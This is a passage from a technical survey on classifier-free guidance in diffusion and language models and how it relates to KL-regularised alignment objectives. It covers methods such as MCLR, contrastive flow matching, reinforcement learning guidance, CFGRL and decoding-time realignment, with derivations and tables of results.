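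Li and colleagues call the weight ρ(y) intractable in practice because it is a ratio of two unknown densities. By Bayes' rule, ρ(y) = pₜ(c|y)/p(c), so a classifier of noisy images would provide it, but classifier-free guidance was designed to remove the need for such a classifier.

### The comparison with RLHF

Based on Theorem 3, Li and colleagues describe guidance as "an implicit inference-time alignment algorithm". An earlier version of their paper had "Establishing the Equivalence" in its title, which they later changed to "Unifying". They also made the abstract more cautious. In one version they claim "a formal equivalence" between guidance and alignment objectives, while in the ICML 2026 version they say that the result "connects" them, a weaker claim that fits the proof better.

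Theorem 3 determines a vector field at each noise level separately, but not what a sampler produces by following that field. In the Gaussian example from Bradley and Nakkiran (conditional variance 1, unconditional variance 2), the additive optimum at η = 2 differs from the gamma-powered distribution at γ = 3 and from the output of both guided samplers.

| Distribution | Variance |
|---|---|
| Gamma-powered | 0.5 |
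| Additive optimum of MCLR | 0.465 |
| Guided DDPM output | 0.3875 |
| Guided DDIM output | 0.25 |

The additive optimum is not even a Gaussian. It is zero beyond ±1.73, a range that contains about 8% of the real conditional data.

The ELBO also does not connect the guided score to the likelihood objective, because guided scores generally do not meet the condition for the bound to be tight. Theorem 3 therefore shows only that the guided score minimises a reweighted substitute for that objective, not that guided samples maximise the likelihood ratio between classes.

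MCLR's fine-tuning objective also differs from the one in RLHF. It penalises KL(p_ref‖p_θ), whereas RLHF penalises KL(p_θ‖p_ref), and it averages over a fixed set of training images instead of the model's own samples. Its "reward" is the model's own log-likelihood ratio, which changes as the model learns. Because of these differences, the optimum involves a subtraction where RLHF has an exponential, and it needs a floor on the density.

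Li and colleagues adapt DPO to class labels, and the resulting objective, CC-DPO, has the same optimum as RLHF with the log-ratio reward. They also study the weighted form of MCLR, whose optimum is the guided score. Neither objective has both properties, so the two results together do not show that guidance solves the RLHF problem.

### Experiments with the unweighted objective

None of the reported training runs uses the weight from Theorem 3. The main experiments also leave out the maximum-likelihood and KL terms. For diffusion models, this leaves only the error of denoising an image with its correct label minus the error of denoising it with a mismatched label.

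In the theory, dropping these terms corresponds to an infinite η. The function h is then proportional to p(x|c) − p(x), which is negative wherever ρ is below 1, so the loss has no finite minimum unless something limits the network. The number of training steps therefore plays the role of the guidance scale. As training continues, the Inception Score and precision rise while recall falls, and FD-DINOv2 first improves and then gets worse. Li and colleagues stop early and report each method at the checkpoint with the best FD-DINOv2, so the quality of the resulting models does not test any of the optima derived above.

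Adding the ordinary denoising loss back makes training slower and steadier. On SiT-XL/2, training reached its best results within 1,000 iterations without the loss, after more than 2,000 with a weight of 1, and after 19,000 with a weight of 5. A weight of 1 improved the best FID and the trade-off between precision and recall, but training without the loss gave the best FD-DINOv2.

The comparison covers four models. EDM2-S and EDM2-L are diffusion models for ImageNet at 64×64 and 512×512 pixels. VAR-d24 is an autoregressive model that generates images from coarse to fine, and SiT-XL/2 is the diffusion transformer described earlier; both work at 256×256. The baselines are CC-DPO, CCA from Chen and colleagues, and direct discriminative optimisation (DDO), which uses the same type of loss as CCA but contrasts real images with generated ones instead of one class with another. Each cell shows FD-DINOv2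 (lower is better), then recall (higher is better).

| Method | EDM2-S | EDM2-L | VAR-d24 | SiT-XL/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 95.20 / 0.614 | 67.70 / 0.610 | 182.12 / 0.623 | 184.36 / 0.683 |
| CFG | 43.75 / 0.565 | 39.86 / 0.512 | 45.08 / 0.542 | 50.23 / 0.506 |
| DDO | 72.97 / 0.642 | 49.47 / 0.652 | not reported | not reported |
| CCA | 62.36 / 0.557 | 51.45 / 0.574 | 46.82 / 0.448 | 60.20 / 0.551 |
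| CC-DPO | 60.98 / 0.536 | 51.92 / 0.544 | 46.63 / 0.433 | 47.20 / 0.451 |
| MCLR | 52.69 / 0.505 | 42.50 / 0.492 | 44.31 / 0.404 | 45.96 / 0.488 |

MCLR has the lowest distance of the training methods on every model. Its distance is lower than that of guidance on VAR-d24 and SiT-XL/2 but higher on both EDM2 models, especially the small one. Its recall is lower than that of guidance on all four models, so it gives up more diversity at these checkpoints. DDO is the only method that increases recall, which is consistent with its different purpose of making generated images resemble real ones. Li and colleagues selected checkpoints by FD-DINOv2 because they found that FID often failed to improve on EDM2 even when guidance or MCLR made the images visibly better.

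The three class-contrastive methods are within 2.5 points of one another on VAR-d24 but much further apart on the EDM2 models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because an autoregressive model can compute likelihoods exactly. In a diffusion model, CCA and CC-DPO must estimate the likelihood under both the new and original models, which adds noise to training. This explanation is plausible, but CC-DPO comes within 1.3 points of MCLR on SiT-XL/2, also a diffusion model. MCLR's lead on EDM2 may still come more from easier optimisation than from a better optimum.

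A model trained with MCLR generates images with half as many network evaluations as guidance needs, 63 instead of 126 on EDM2. Fine-tuning takes a modest amount of compute. On four A40 GPUs, EDM2-S reached a distance of 56 in 5 hours 23 minutes with one mismatched label per image, and 52 in 18 hours 40 minutes with several. But training fixes the strength, whereas a user of guidance can change γ for every sample. Guidance can also be applied after MCLR training, which gave the EDM2 models a higher best Inception Score and precision.

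### Contrastive flow matching

Stoica, Ramanujan and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Flow Matching*, use a similar loss but reach a different optimum. In flow matching, the network predicts the velocity of a sample on its way from noise to data, which is a linear function of the score and the sample. Their loss is

‖v − u‖² − λ ‖v − ũ‖²,

where v is the predicted velocity, u is the true velocity for the training image, and ũ is the velocity for an unrelated image and noise sample. Since ũ has nothing to do with the current noisy image, its average is the same everywhere: the mean velocity T of the whole training set. The optimum is

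(v_c − λT) / (1 − λ),

with v_c the ordinary conditional velocity. The loss has a minimum as long as λ is below 1, and Stoica and colleagues use λ = 0.05.

Subtracting T from both sides shows that the loss multiplies the difference between v_c and the global mean by 1/(1−λ), an increase of 5.3% at λ = 0.05. Guidance instead amplifies the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions *at the same noisy image*. If the label carried no information, guidance would do nothing, but contrastive flow matching would still change the model. For example, for a single class of one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean zero and variance 0.25, the deterministic sampler would produce a variance of 0.25^(1/0.95), or about 0.232.

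The small change is still effective in practice. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, without guidance, it lowered FID from 20.01 to 16.32 for SiT-XL/2 and from 42.28 to 33.39 for the smaller SiT-B/2. With REPA, the results for SiT-XL/2 depended strongly on λ.

| λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 11.14 | 10.93 | 9.93 | 7.29 | 9.86 | 19.21 |

Most of the advantage disappears once the sampler uses guidance. With the guidance settings tuned separately for each model, the FID was 1.97 with contrastive training and 2.09 without it. This may be partly because Stoica and colleagues multiply the guided velocity by 1−λ and add λT, to keep guidance and the contrastive correction from conflicting. If the network's conditional and unconditional predictions are both optimal, this step exactly cancels the contrastive correction and leaves ordinary guidance. The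 contrastive model then differs from the model trained without contrast only at noise levels where the sampler applies no guidance.

Li and colleagues compared the two contrastive losses by fine-tuning the same base model. MCLR kept improving for longer, while contrastive flow matching improved briefly and then deteriorated quickly. But the settings put contrastive flow matching at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues gave the contrastive term a weight of 1 and the ordinary loss an additional weight of 0, 1 or 5, which is equivalent to λ = 1, 0.5 and 0.167. All three exceed 0.15, a value at which Stoica and colleagues had already found worse results than with no contrastive term, and at λ = 1 the loss has no minimum. The experiment shows that MCLR is much more robust to a strong contrastive term, but it does not compare the methods at their best settings.

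Stoica and colleagues also report that their loss reaches the baseline's FID in a ninth of the training iterations. Li and colleagues object that a lower FID can come from trading diversity for fidelity, as it does with guidance, and that a claim of faster training requires a comparison at equal precision and recall. In their own runs, recall fell substantially. But at λ = 0.05, Stoica and colleagues measured a recall of 0.64 for SiT-XL/2 with REPA, against 0.65 for the baseline, and precision rose from 0.67 to 0.71.

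## Mixing a base model with a reward-trained model

The claim that guidance maximises a regularised reward is more informative when developers choose the reward in advance, such as a learned model of human preferences or a check that an image contains the right words. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) start from a model already trained on such a reward with KL coefficient β. They mix its predictions with those of the base model during sampling, and argue that a mixture at guidance scale γ acts like a model trained at β/γ. Retraining at β/γ and comparing the result with the mixture would test this directly.

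### Changing the KL coefficient after training

Let q be the base model and p the trained one. If training reached its optimum, p is proportional to q exp(r/β), and the ordinary guidance formula applied to the two models gives

q^(1−γ) p^γ ∝ q^(1−γ) [q exp(r/β)]^γ = q exp(γr/β).

This is the KL-optimal distribution for the same reward at the coefficient β/γ. A scale of 0 returns the base model and a scale of 1 the trained one. Scales between 0 and 1 weaken the training, and scales above 1 extrapolate beyond it. The normalising constant of p drops out, and nobody needs to evaluate the reward again. Jin and colleagues call the method Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG). (They write w for the scale, as do most of the works below, and it equals γ in each case.)

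The derivation concerns finished images, but the sampler mixes scores at every noise level. Jin and colleagues address this by letting the noise go to zero, where the mixed score is the score of q^(1−γ) p^γ. This covers only the end of the sampling path. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, derive RLG as a special case of a method that combines several pairs of models. They state that the mixed scores need not lead to the KL-optimal distribution even if every score is exact, because adding noise does not commute with multiplying densities.

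*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi et al., 2025) independently derives the same mixture as an approximation. It replaces the exact correction to the base model's score, the gradient of log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ], with the gradient of E[r(x₀)/β | xₜ]. This approximate correction is proportional to 1/β, so dividing β by γ multiplies it by γ, which gives the mixing formula.

In the earlier example, half of a noisy image's completions have reward 0 and half have reward 2. Mixing at γ = 2 doubles the exact logarithm for β = 1 to 2.87, but the correct value at β = 0.5 is 3.33. If all the completions had reward 1 instead, doubling would give the correct value of 2. The replacement therefore makes the mixture undervalue noisy images whose reward is still uncertain.

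### Did training reach its optimum?

The other assumption is that p is q exp(r/β), normalised. Real training departs from this even when it converges, because the KL divergence between finished images is hard to compute. Developers instead penalise the divergence at each denoising step, according to *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026). Cheng and colleagues note that the sum of these penalties is an upper bound on the divergence between outputs.

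The two penalties can have different optima. With a step-level penalty, training can reweight the paths from a given starting noise, but it can't change the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose that in the base model, half of the starting noises always lead to images with reward 0 and the other half to images with reward 2. Training then leaves the proportions at 50:50, although the KL-optimal share of the better images at β = 1 is 88%. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) describes two known remedies for this kind of bias, which are to control the distribution of the starting noise or to use a "memoryless" noise schedule, under which the finished image does not depend on the starting noise.

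Several of the models that Jin and colleagues tested were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rates each image against others made for the same prompt. They acknowledge that GRPO's optimum is not an exponentially reweighted base model, so β/γ has no exact meaning for those models. They also note that mixing scores does not guarantee the intended distribution.

### A mild test in one dimension

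Jin and colleagues checked the theory on a mixture of two Gaussians, 0.7 N(−2.5, 0.25) + 0.3 N(2.5, 0.49), with a reward of 0.1x and β = 0.3. They trained a small flow-matching model with a policy gradient and sampled from it at several values of γ. The histograms closely matched the theoretical curves.

This reward makes the task easy, because guidance is exact for a linear reward on a single Gaussian. Only the balance between the two clusters tests the theory. The right-hand cluster should hold 30% of the samples in the base model, 69.7% after training, and 92.7% at γ = 2.

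Even that balance is a weak test of the mixing. If the clusters were narrow enough to treat as points, the correct share at γ = 2 would be 92.3%, and a deterministic sampler with exact scores would produce about 90.5%. Few readers would spot that difference in a histogram, and training at β = 0.16 instead of 0.15 would cause the same difference.

With a quadratic reward, mixing the two models can miss the intended β. Take N(0, 2) as the base model and −x²/4 as the reward. Training at β = 1 gives N(0, 1), so mixing the two models at γ = 3 repeats the Gaussian example from Bradley and Nakkiran. The deterministic sampler would then produce the distribution that training at β = 1/7 gives, instead of the intended β = 1/3.

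### Extrapolation on images

For images, Jin and colleagues used public models that other groups had trained with various algorithms. PickScore is a learned model of human preferences, and GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The file-size row is for a model trained to make images that compress badly, and it gives sizes relative to the base model's images.

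| Task | Base, γ = 0 | Trained, γ = 1 | Best result | Largest γ tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DPO | 20.03 | 20.39 | 20.56 (γ = 2.4) | 20.56 (γ = 2.4) |
| PickScore, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GRPO | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.59 (γ = 2.6) | 23.56 (γ = 2.8) |
| GenEval, % correct | 64.44 | 93.20 | 94.35 (γ = 1.4) | 94.25 (γ = 1.6) |
| Text rendering, accuracy | 0.543 | 0.886 | 0.930 (γ = 2.8) | 0.930 (γ = 2.8) |
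| Filling in missing regions, preference score | 0.080 | 0.358 | 0.368 (γ = 1.4) | 0.366 (γ = 1.6) |
| File size | 1 | 1.35 | 1.43 (γ = 1.6) | 1.37 (γ = 3) |

Extrapolation beat the trained model on every task, but the gain was usually much smaller than the gain from training. Qualities that the reward doesn't measure got worse. As text accuracy rose from 0.886 to 0.930, the aesthetic score fell from 5.20 to 5.00. In the GRPO model trained on PickScore, the ImageReward score stayed near 1.40 up to γ = 2, then fell to 1.36 at γ = 2.8.

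Those losses are consistent with the theory, but a fall in the reward used for training is not. For the KL-optimal distribution, the derivative of the average reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which is never negative, so raising γ should never lower the average reward. Most of the declines in the table are too small to mean much, but the fall in file size from 1.43 to 1.37 is larger. Either that model was not at the optimum, or the mixed sampler did not sample from its target distribution, or both.

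All the image runs also used ordinary text guidance, at scales between 4.5 and 7.5, which the derivation does not include. Jin and colleagues did not retrain any image model at β/γ, so their results show that extrapolation is useful, but not that it matches training with a smaller KL coefficient. Cheng and colleagues made that comparison by retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5 at separate KL coefficients, with a reward for agreement between image and text. They found that mixing at γ = 0.2 and γ = 2 gave images similar to those from the retrained models. This similarity is better evidence of equivalence than a higher score, but it does not establish that the two distributions match.

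### Conditioning on good actions

In robotics and game playing, a policy is a distribution over actions a in a given state s. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies guidance to policies that generate actions by diffusion or flow matching. The policies learn offline, meaning only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The paper's method, CFGRL, labels each recorded action as optimal or not, trains one network with and without the label, and guides towards "optimal" when choosing an action.

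The labels come from the advantage A(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a minus the average for the recorded policy in that state. If the probability of the label "optimal" is proportional to some function f(A), guidance aims at

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) f(A(s, a))^γ,

where π₀ is the recorded policy. With f(A) = exp(A) this is the KL-optimal policy for the advantage at β = 1/γ. Here γ replaces a hyperparameter that other methods must fix before training.

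Frans and colleagues prove that the target policy is at least as good as π₀ for any f that is bounded, never negative and never decreasing. Write Q(s, a) for the expected future reward after action a. Under the new policy, its average in a given state is

E₀[Q f^γ] / E₀[f^γ],

with both averages taken under π₀. Since Q and f^γ both rise with the advantage, they can't be negatively correlated, so the ratio is at least E₀[Q]. This shows that switching policies for a single action does no harm. The classical policy improvement theorem then extends the result to switching permanently.

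The theorem compares each guided policy with π₀. It does not show that γ = 3 is better than γ = 1, because the advantages describe what happens when the recorded policy takes over after one action. By contrast, *PrefPI* (2026) replaces the advantage with people's preferences between whole trajectories and shows that, in its idealised setting, increasing the guidance strength never lowers the expected utility. Both results assume exact sampling from the reweighted distribution.

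### A guidance scale that should do nothing

In their main offline experiments, Frans and colleagues use the simplest label, which counts an action as optimal if its advantage is zero or more. Then f is always 0 or 1, so raising it to a positive power changes nothing. For every γ above zero, the target is the recorded policy restricted to actions with a non-negative advantage. Frans and colleagues note this and add that varying γ "can still improve performance in practice".

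The gain therefore can't come from a smaller KL coefficient. One likely source is the sampler's error. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that strong guidance drives samples to the outer edge of the chosen class when the classes are separate, as good and bad actions are here. Suppose the recorded actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the advantage of action a is a. The target is then an even spread between 0 and 1, with an average advantage of 0.5. Guidance pushes actions away from the bad half and towards 1, which raises the average. If the best actions were instead just above zero, the same push would do harm.

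Imperfect training could also contribute. A network that depends too weakly on the label would produce some bad actions at γ = 1, and extra guidance would remove them. Frans and colleagues also found that one network shared between the labelled and unlabelled policies extrapolated better than two separate networks. This choice would make no difference if the scores were exact, so at least part of the effect of guidance depends on how the network learned.

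The comparison covered nine tasks from OGBench and eight robot manipulation tasks from Robomimic. All methods used the same estimates of future reward, and Frans and colleagues tuned each method's strength for each task. The most relevant baseline is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which trains a policy directly on actions weighted by exp(A/β) and so does aim at the KL-optimal policy. On the manipulation tasks, CFGRL had the highest success rate on seven and tied on the other. On one version of the "square" task, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, against 15.6% for AWR with a diffusion policy. On OGBench, CFGRL was best on four tasks, tied on one and lost on four. One of its losses was on the large point maze, where it succeeded 75.0% of the time and two other methods reached 98.3%. Each figure averages only four training runs, and CFGRL's standard deviation on that maze was 43 percentage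 points.

With the yes-or-no label, CFGRL targets a different policy from AWR, so it can outperform AWR without being better at solving AWR's problem. CFGRL also lets you change γ without retraining, whereas AWR needs a new training run for each β.

In another set of experiments, the label is a goal, such as a position in a maze. Imitating recorded actions that later reached goal g gives a policy proportional to π₀(a|s) p(g|s, a). The probability of reaching the goal varies smoothly from action to action, so γ should matter. Guidance at scale γ aims at the KL-optimal policy for the reward log p(g|s, a) with β = 1/γ. This matches the earlier derivation with an unconditional reference, but the reward now has a meaning outside the model.

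Across 24 tasks, raising γ from 1 to 3 increased the mean success rate on 17 and lowered it on three, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. Success rose from 4% to 30% on the giant point maze and from 13% to 37% on a vision-based cube-moving task. On some tasks, the success rate fell again beyond a certain γ, and Frans and colleagues suspect that this was because the policy had moved too far from its data.

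CFGRL can only amplify what is already in its fixed dataset. *CFG-Policy* (2026) instead keeps the pretrained policy frozen and trains a second policy by trial and error to increase the reward of their guided combination.

### Preference as the condition

In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) use the same mixture as Jin and colleagues for a different purpose. They argue that diffusion models overfit when trained with DPO for long. In a toy example with eight Gaussian clusters, half of them marked as preferred, prolonged DPO training made some clusters disappear. Their method, Preference-Guided Diffusion (PGD), trains the model only lightly and then uses guidance to strengthen the effect of that training. It uses the base model as the unconditional model and the fine-tuned model as the model conditioned on a sample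 being preferred.

If training stops early, the model has not reached q exp(r/β), so setting γ to 6 is not equivalent to dividing β by 6. Jiang and colleagues explain the effect of γ differently. When training moves the network only a little, the change in its output is nearly linear in the change in its weights, so multiplying the output change by γ continues in the direction training had begun. On this account, γ acts more like extra training time than like a change in β.

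A second version, cPGD, dispenses with DPO. It fine-tunes one copy of the base model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, both with the ordinary denoising loss. During sampling it adds γ times the difference between the two scores to the base score. At zero noise the target is

q(x) [p₊(x)/p₋(x)]^γ,

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the preferred and rejected images.

If both images in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution d for a given prompt, and P(x) is the probability that people prefer x to a random alternative, then p₊ is 2 d(x) P(x) and p₋ is 2 d(x) [1 − P(x)]. Their ratio is P/(1−P), the odds that x wins. An image that wins 80% of its comparisons has odds of 4, so at γ = 2 its density rises by a factor of 16. Because d cancels, the reward depends on people's choices rather than on the generator whose samples they judged. With accurate models, cPGD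 would therefore target a KL-optimal distribution for a reward that is meaningful in its own right, although its sampler still mixes scores separately at each noise level.

Jiang and colleagues compared images from each method with those of the unmodified base model, using six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
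|---|---|---|
| Public DPO model | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |

PGD clearly improved on DPO for the larger model but not for the smaller one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model trained with KTO, which learns from ratings of single images, beat both versions with 69.9%. Jiang and colleagues also transferred the PGD correction to the public DPO version of Stable Diffusion XL, which raised its win rate from 65.2% to 74.8%.

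On Stable Diffusion XL, scores rose until γ reached about 6 and then fell, and images became more chaotic at very high scales. The drop was smaller for models trained for fewer steps. PGD doubles the compute needed for sampling, but Jiang and colleagues distilled the cPGD mixture into a single network that still beat its competitors.

### A guided model as the reference

All these methods apply guidance after training, but guidance can also enter the training objective through the choice of reference model. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which makes much better images with guidance. On a set of general prompts, its ImageReward score is 0.92 with guidance (γ = 4.5) and −0.50 without it (γ = 1). To save compute, many training methods turn guidance off and keep the new model close to the unguided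 original. Cao and colleagues keep it close to the guided original instead.

Let μ_γ be the distribution of images that the original model produces at guidance scale γ, and μ₁ the distribution without extra guidance. For any new distribution p,

E_p[r] − β KL(p‖μ_γ) = E_p[r + β log(μ_γ/μ₁)] − β KL(p‖μ₁).

Penalising KL divergence from the guided model is therefore the same as penalising KL divergence from the unguided one and adding β log(μ_γ/μ₁) to the reward. This holds for whatever distribution the guided sampler produces, even if it is not the gamma-powered distribution. If guidance did produce the gamma-powered distribution, the added term would be βη times the log-ratio reward, plus a constant. At γ = 4.5, the coefficient βη is 3.5β.

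Cao and colleagues train on a different objective. They add noise to finished images and penalise the squared difference between the guided velocities of the new model and the original. They state in an appendix that this penalty is "not identified with" the KL divergence between outputs. Metzer and colleagues could convert squared differences into a KL divergence because they accumulated them along the paths of a stochastic sampler. Cao and colleagues instead average them over re-noised images, and guided samples do not pass through those states in the same proportions.

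The penalty also constrains only the guided combination. Suppose that training changes the conditional velocity by h and the unconditional velocity by γh/(γ−1). The guided velocity then changes by

γh + (1−γ) γh/(γ−1) = 0,

so the penalty is zero however large h is. At γ = 4.5 the unconditional change is about 1.29h. The model's images at that scale stay the same, but its images at any other scale may not. The additional reward helps to explain why a guided reference could preserve image quality, but it does not describe the loss that the model minimises.

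Cao and colleagues trained with and without guidance on three tasks. They used ImageReward to check general quality on prompts from outside those tasks.

| Task | Score, unguided training | Score, guided training | ImageReward, unguided | ImageReward, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| PickScore | 23.52 | 23.57 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

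The large gain in quality on GenEval cannot be attributed to the guided reference alone, because guided training also used guidance to generate the training and evaluation images. Cao and colleagues evaluated the unguided version without guidance on GenEval and PickScore. They evaluated both versions at γ = 4.5 only on text rendering, where the unguided version had the slightly higher ImageReward score.

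A separate experiment compared the implicit reward from guidance with an explicit preference reward, PickScore. Guided training on text accuracy alone reached an ImageReward score of 0.79, while unguided training on a mixture of text accuracy and PickScore reached 0.58. Cao and colleagues take this as support for the view that guidance acts as a built-in preference reward. But the evidence is weak, because unguided training on text accuracy alone had scored 0.83, so adding PickScore had lowered the score in this setting.

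Stronger guidance in the reference did not always help. On a model of human preferences, the original model scored 10.04 at γ = 6, slightly higher than its 9.96 at γ = 4.5. But training at γ = 6 produced oversaturated images and deteriorated sharply after 150 steps.

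## Language models that write one token at a time

A language model gives an exact probability to every text, so the effect of mixing two models is easier to work out than in diffusion. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced the mixture for text in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, before Jin and colleagues used it for images. Let q(y) be the reference model's probability of a whole text y in answer to a prompt, and p(y) the probability under an aligned model trained on a reward r with KL coefficient β. If training reached its optimum, the normalised mixture q(y)^(1−γ) p(y)^γ over whole texts is exactly the KL-optimal distribution for r with coefficient β/γ, by the same algebra as for images. Liu and colleagues call their method decoding-time realignment, or DeRa, and write λ for γ.

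### One normaliser or many

A language model picks each token a given a prefix s, which consists of the prompt and the text so far. In the exact mixture, the weight of a text is the product of q(a|s)^(1−γ) p(a|s)^γ over all its tokens, and a single constant normalises all texts together. Computing this constant would require a sum over every possible text. DeRa avoids the sum by mixing the logits of the two models before each token and applying a softmax, which divides by

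N(s) = Σₐ q(a|s)^(1−γ) p(a|s)^γ

after every prefix. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which uses the same kind of mixture during training, points out that the product of these normalisers depends on the path the text takes, so the two distributions differ.

Two-token texts are enough to show the difference. Suppose the vocabulary is A and B, and the reference model samples each token uniformly. The aligned model does the same, except that when the first token is A, it samples the second with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

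| Text | Reference | Aligned | Exact mixture, γ = 2 | Token mixing, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |

Under the exact mixture, 62.1% of texts start with A. Under token mixing, 50% do, because both models give the first token the same logits, so mixing them changes nothing. After A, token mixing gives the second token the correct probabilities, 0.988 and 0.012.

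Token mixing leaves out the total weight of the continuations that could follow each token. After A the weights of the two continuations sum to 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64, and after B they sum to 1, so the exact probability of A is 1.64/2.64 = 0.621. The factor 1.64 is exp[(γ−1)R], where R is the Rényi divergence of order γ between the aligned and reference distributions over continuations. This factor therefore plays the same role as the Rényi correction in diffusion.

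The error grows quickly with γ.

| γ | Missing factor after A | Exact probability of A | Token mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.472 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.621 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9.45 | 0.904 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 179 | 0.994 | 0.5 |

The missing factor can also grow with sequence length. If ten such lopsided choices followed A instead of one, the factor at γ = 2 would be 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, and the exact probability of A would be 0.993.

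For a whole text, the normaliser after each prefix is itself the exponential of a Rényi divergence, R(s), between the two models' next-token distributions. Token mixing therefore gives each text the probability

constant × p★(y) × exp[−(γ−1) Σ R(s)],

where p★ is the exact mixture and the sum runs over the prefixes of y. For γ > 1, a text loses probability whenever it passes through prefixes where the two models disagree. The path formula for deterministic diffusion sampling has the same form, with the squared difference between two scores in place of R(s).

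Because the reference in the example is uniform, mixing at γ = 2 is the same as sampling from the aligned model at a temperature of 0.5. Low-temperature sampling therefore has the same flaw, since it sharpens each choice of token without sharpening the distribution over whole texts. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason people use beam search, which tracks several partial texts at once, to find likely texts.

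Alami and colleagues also tried to sample from an exact mixture. They fine-tuned a language model as a GFlowNet, a method that trains a sampler to produce each text with probability proportional to a given weight, here the unnormalised mixture. Training on the sampler's examples made their models worse from the first iteration. They attribute this to the sampler's poor quality, having fine-tuned it on only 1,000 prompts, so the result is not evidence against the exact mixture.

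### The advantage at the old coefficient

The soft value explains why multiplying a log-ratio by γ is not enough. For a prefix s it is

V_β(s) = β log E[exp(r(y)/β) | s],

with the average over the reference model's continuations. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) writes it as a recursion that starts from the reward of the finished text and works backwards one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that if a reward arrives only at the end, an optimally aligned model satisfies

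β log [p(a|s)/q(a|s)] = V_β(s+a) − V_β(s),

where s+a is the prefix with the new token attached. The right-hand side is the advantage of the token, the amount by which choosing it raises the soft value.

Token mixing multiplies the log-ratio by γ, making it γ/β times the advantage computed at coefficient β. The log-ratio for the KL-optimal model at coefficient β/γ has the same multiplier, but its advantage is computed at β/γ instead of β.

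In the example, β = 1 and the reward is the log-ratio of the two models, which is 0.588 for AA, −1.609 for AB and zero for the other two texts. The value after B is zero for every β, but the value after A depends on β.

| β | Soft value after A |
|---|---|
| very large | −0.511 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.247 |
| close to 0 | 0.588 |

When the penalty for divergence is high, the model can't do much to avoid the bad text AB, so A is a poor first token. When the penalty is low, the model can nearly always produce AA, so A is a good first token. At β = 1 these effects cancel and the log-ratio for the first token is zero. Scaling this log-ratio still gives zero, even though A is the better choice at β = 0.5.

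The same limitation applies to proxy tuning, in which the log-ratio comes from a small model and steers a larger one. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as adding the small model's optimal advantage to the large model's logits, but the advantage still depends on the coefficient used to train the small model.

### A short-sighted objective

Token mixing is KL-optimal for a different problem, in which each token is a separate decision. After a prefix s, it chooses the next-token distribution π that maximises

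E_π[V_β(s+a)] − (β/γ) KL(π ‖ q(·|s)).

The first term is the expected reward if the aligned model wrote the rest of the text, minus β times the divergence at later tokens. The second term penalises divergence at the current token with weight β/γ. The sampler therefore chooses each token as if the lower weight applied only to that token, but then applies the lower weight again at the next one.

In the example at γ = 2, the objective over whole texts (average reward minus 0.5 times the KL divergence) is 0.139 for the exact mixture and 0.124 for token mixing. The difference is small here because only one token affects what follows.

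Training objectives can be similarly short-sighted. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one target that reweights whole responses by exp(reward/β) and another that reweights single tokens by exp(advantage/β), using the advantage under the model that generated the data. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the gradients of sequence-level and token-level penalties. With a sequence-level penalty, the gradient for each token includes the divergence at all later tokens, whereas with a token-level penalty it includes only the divergence at that token.

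Token mixing is exact if and only if the product of the normalisers N(s) is the same for every text, as it is when N(s) is the same after every prefix of a given length. This holds for answers of one token, and at γ = 0 and γ = 1. It also holds if alignment changed only the first token, for example whether to answer "yes" or "no", and left all continuations as they were. It would also hold if the reward were a sum of separate scores for each position and the reference model chose its tokens independently. Real text does not meet this condition because, for example, a refusal and a compliant answer can begin with the same words and then lead to very different amounts of disagreement between the models.

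### Comparing realigned and retrained models

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with separate models trained at β/γ, a comparison that Jin and colleagues left out for images. Their first test used a known reward, which gave a small summarisation model 0 for a summary of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. They trained the model at β = 0.1, then compared DeRa with retrained models at several values of γ. The average rewards were similar, and so were the distributions of summary lengths, which is stronger evidence than a matching average.

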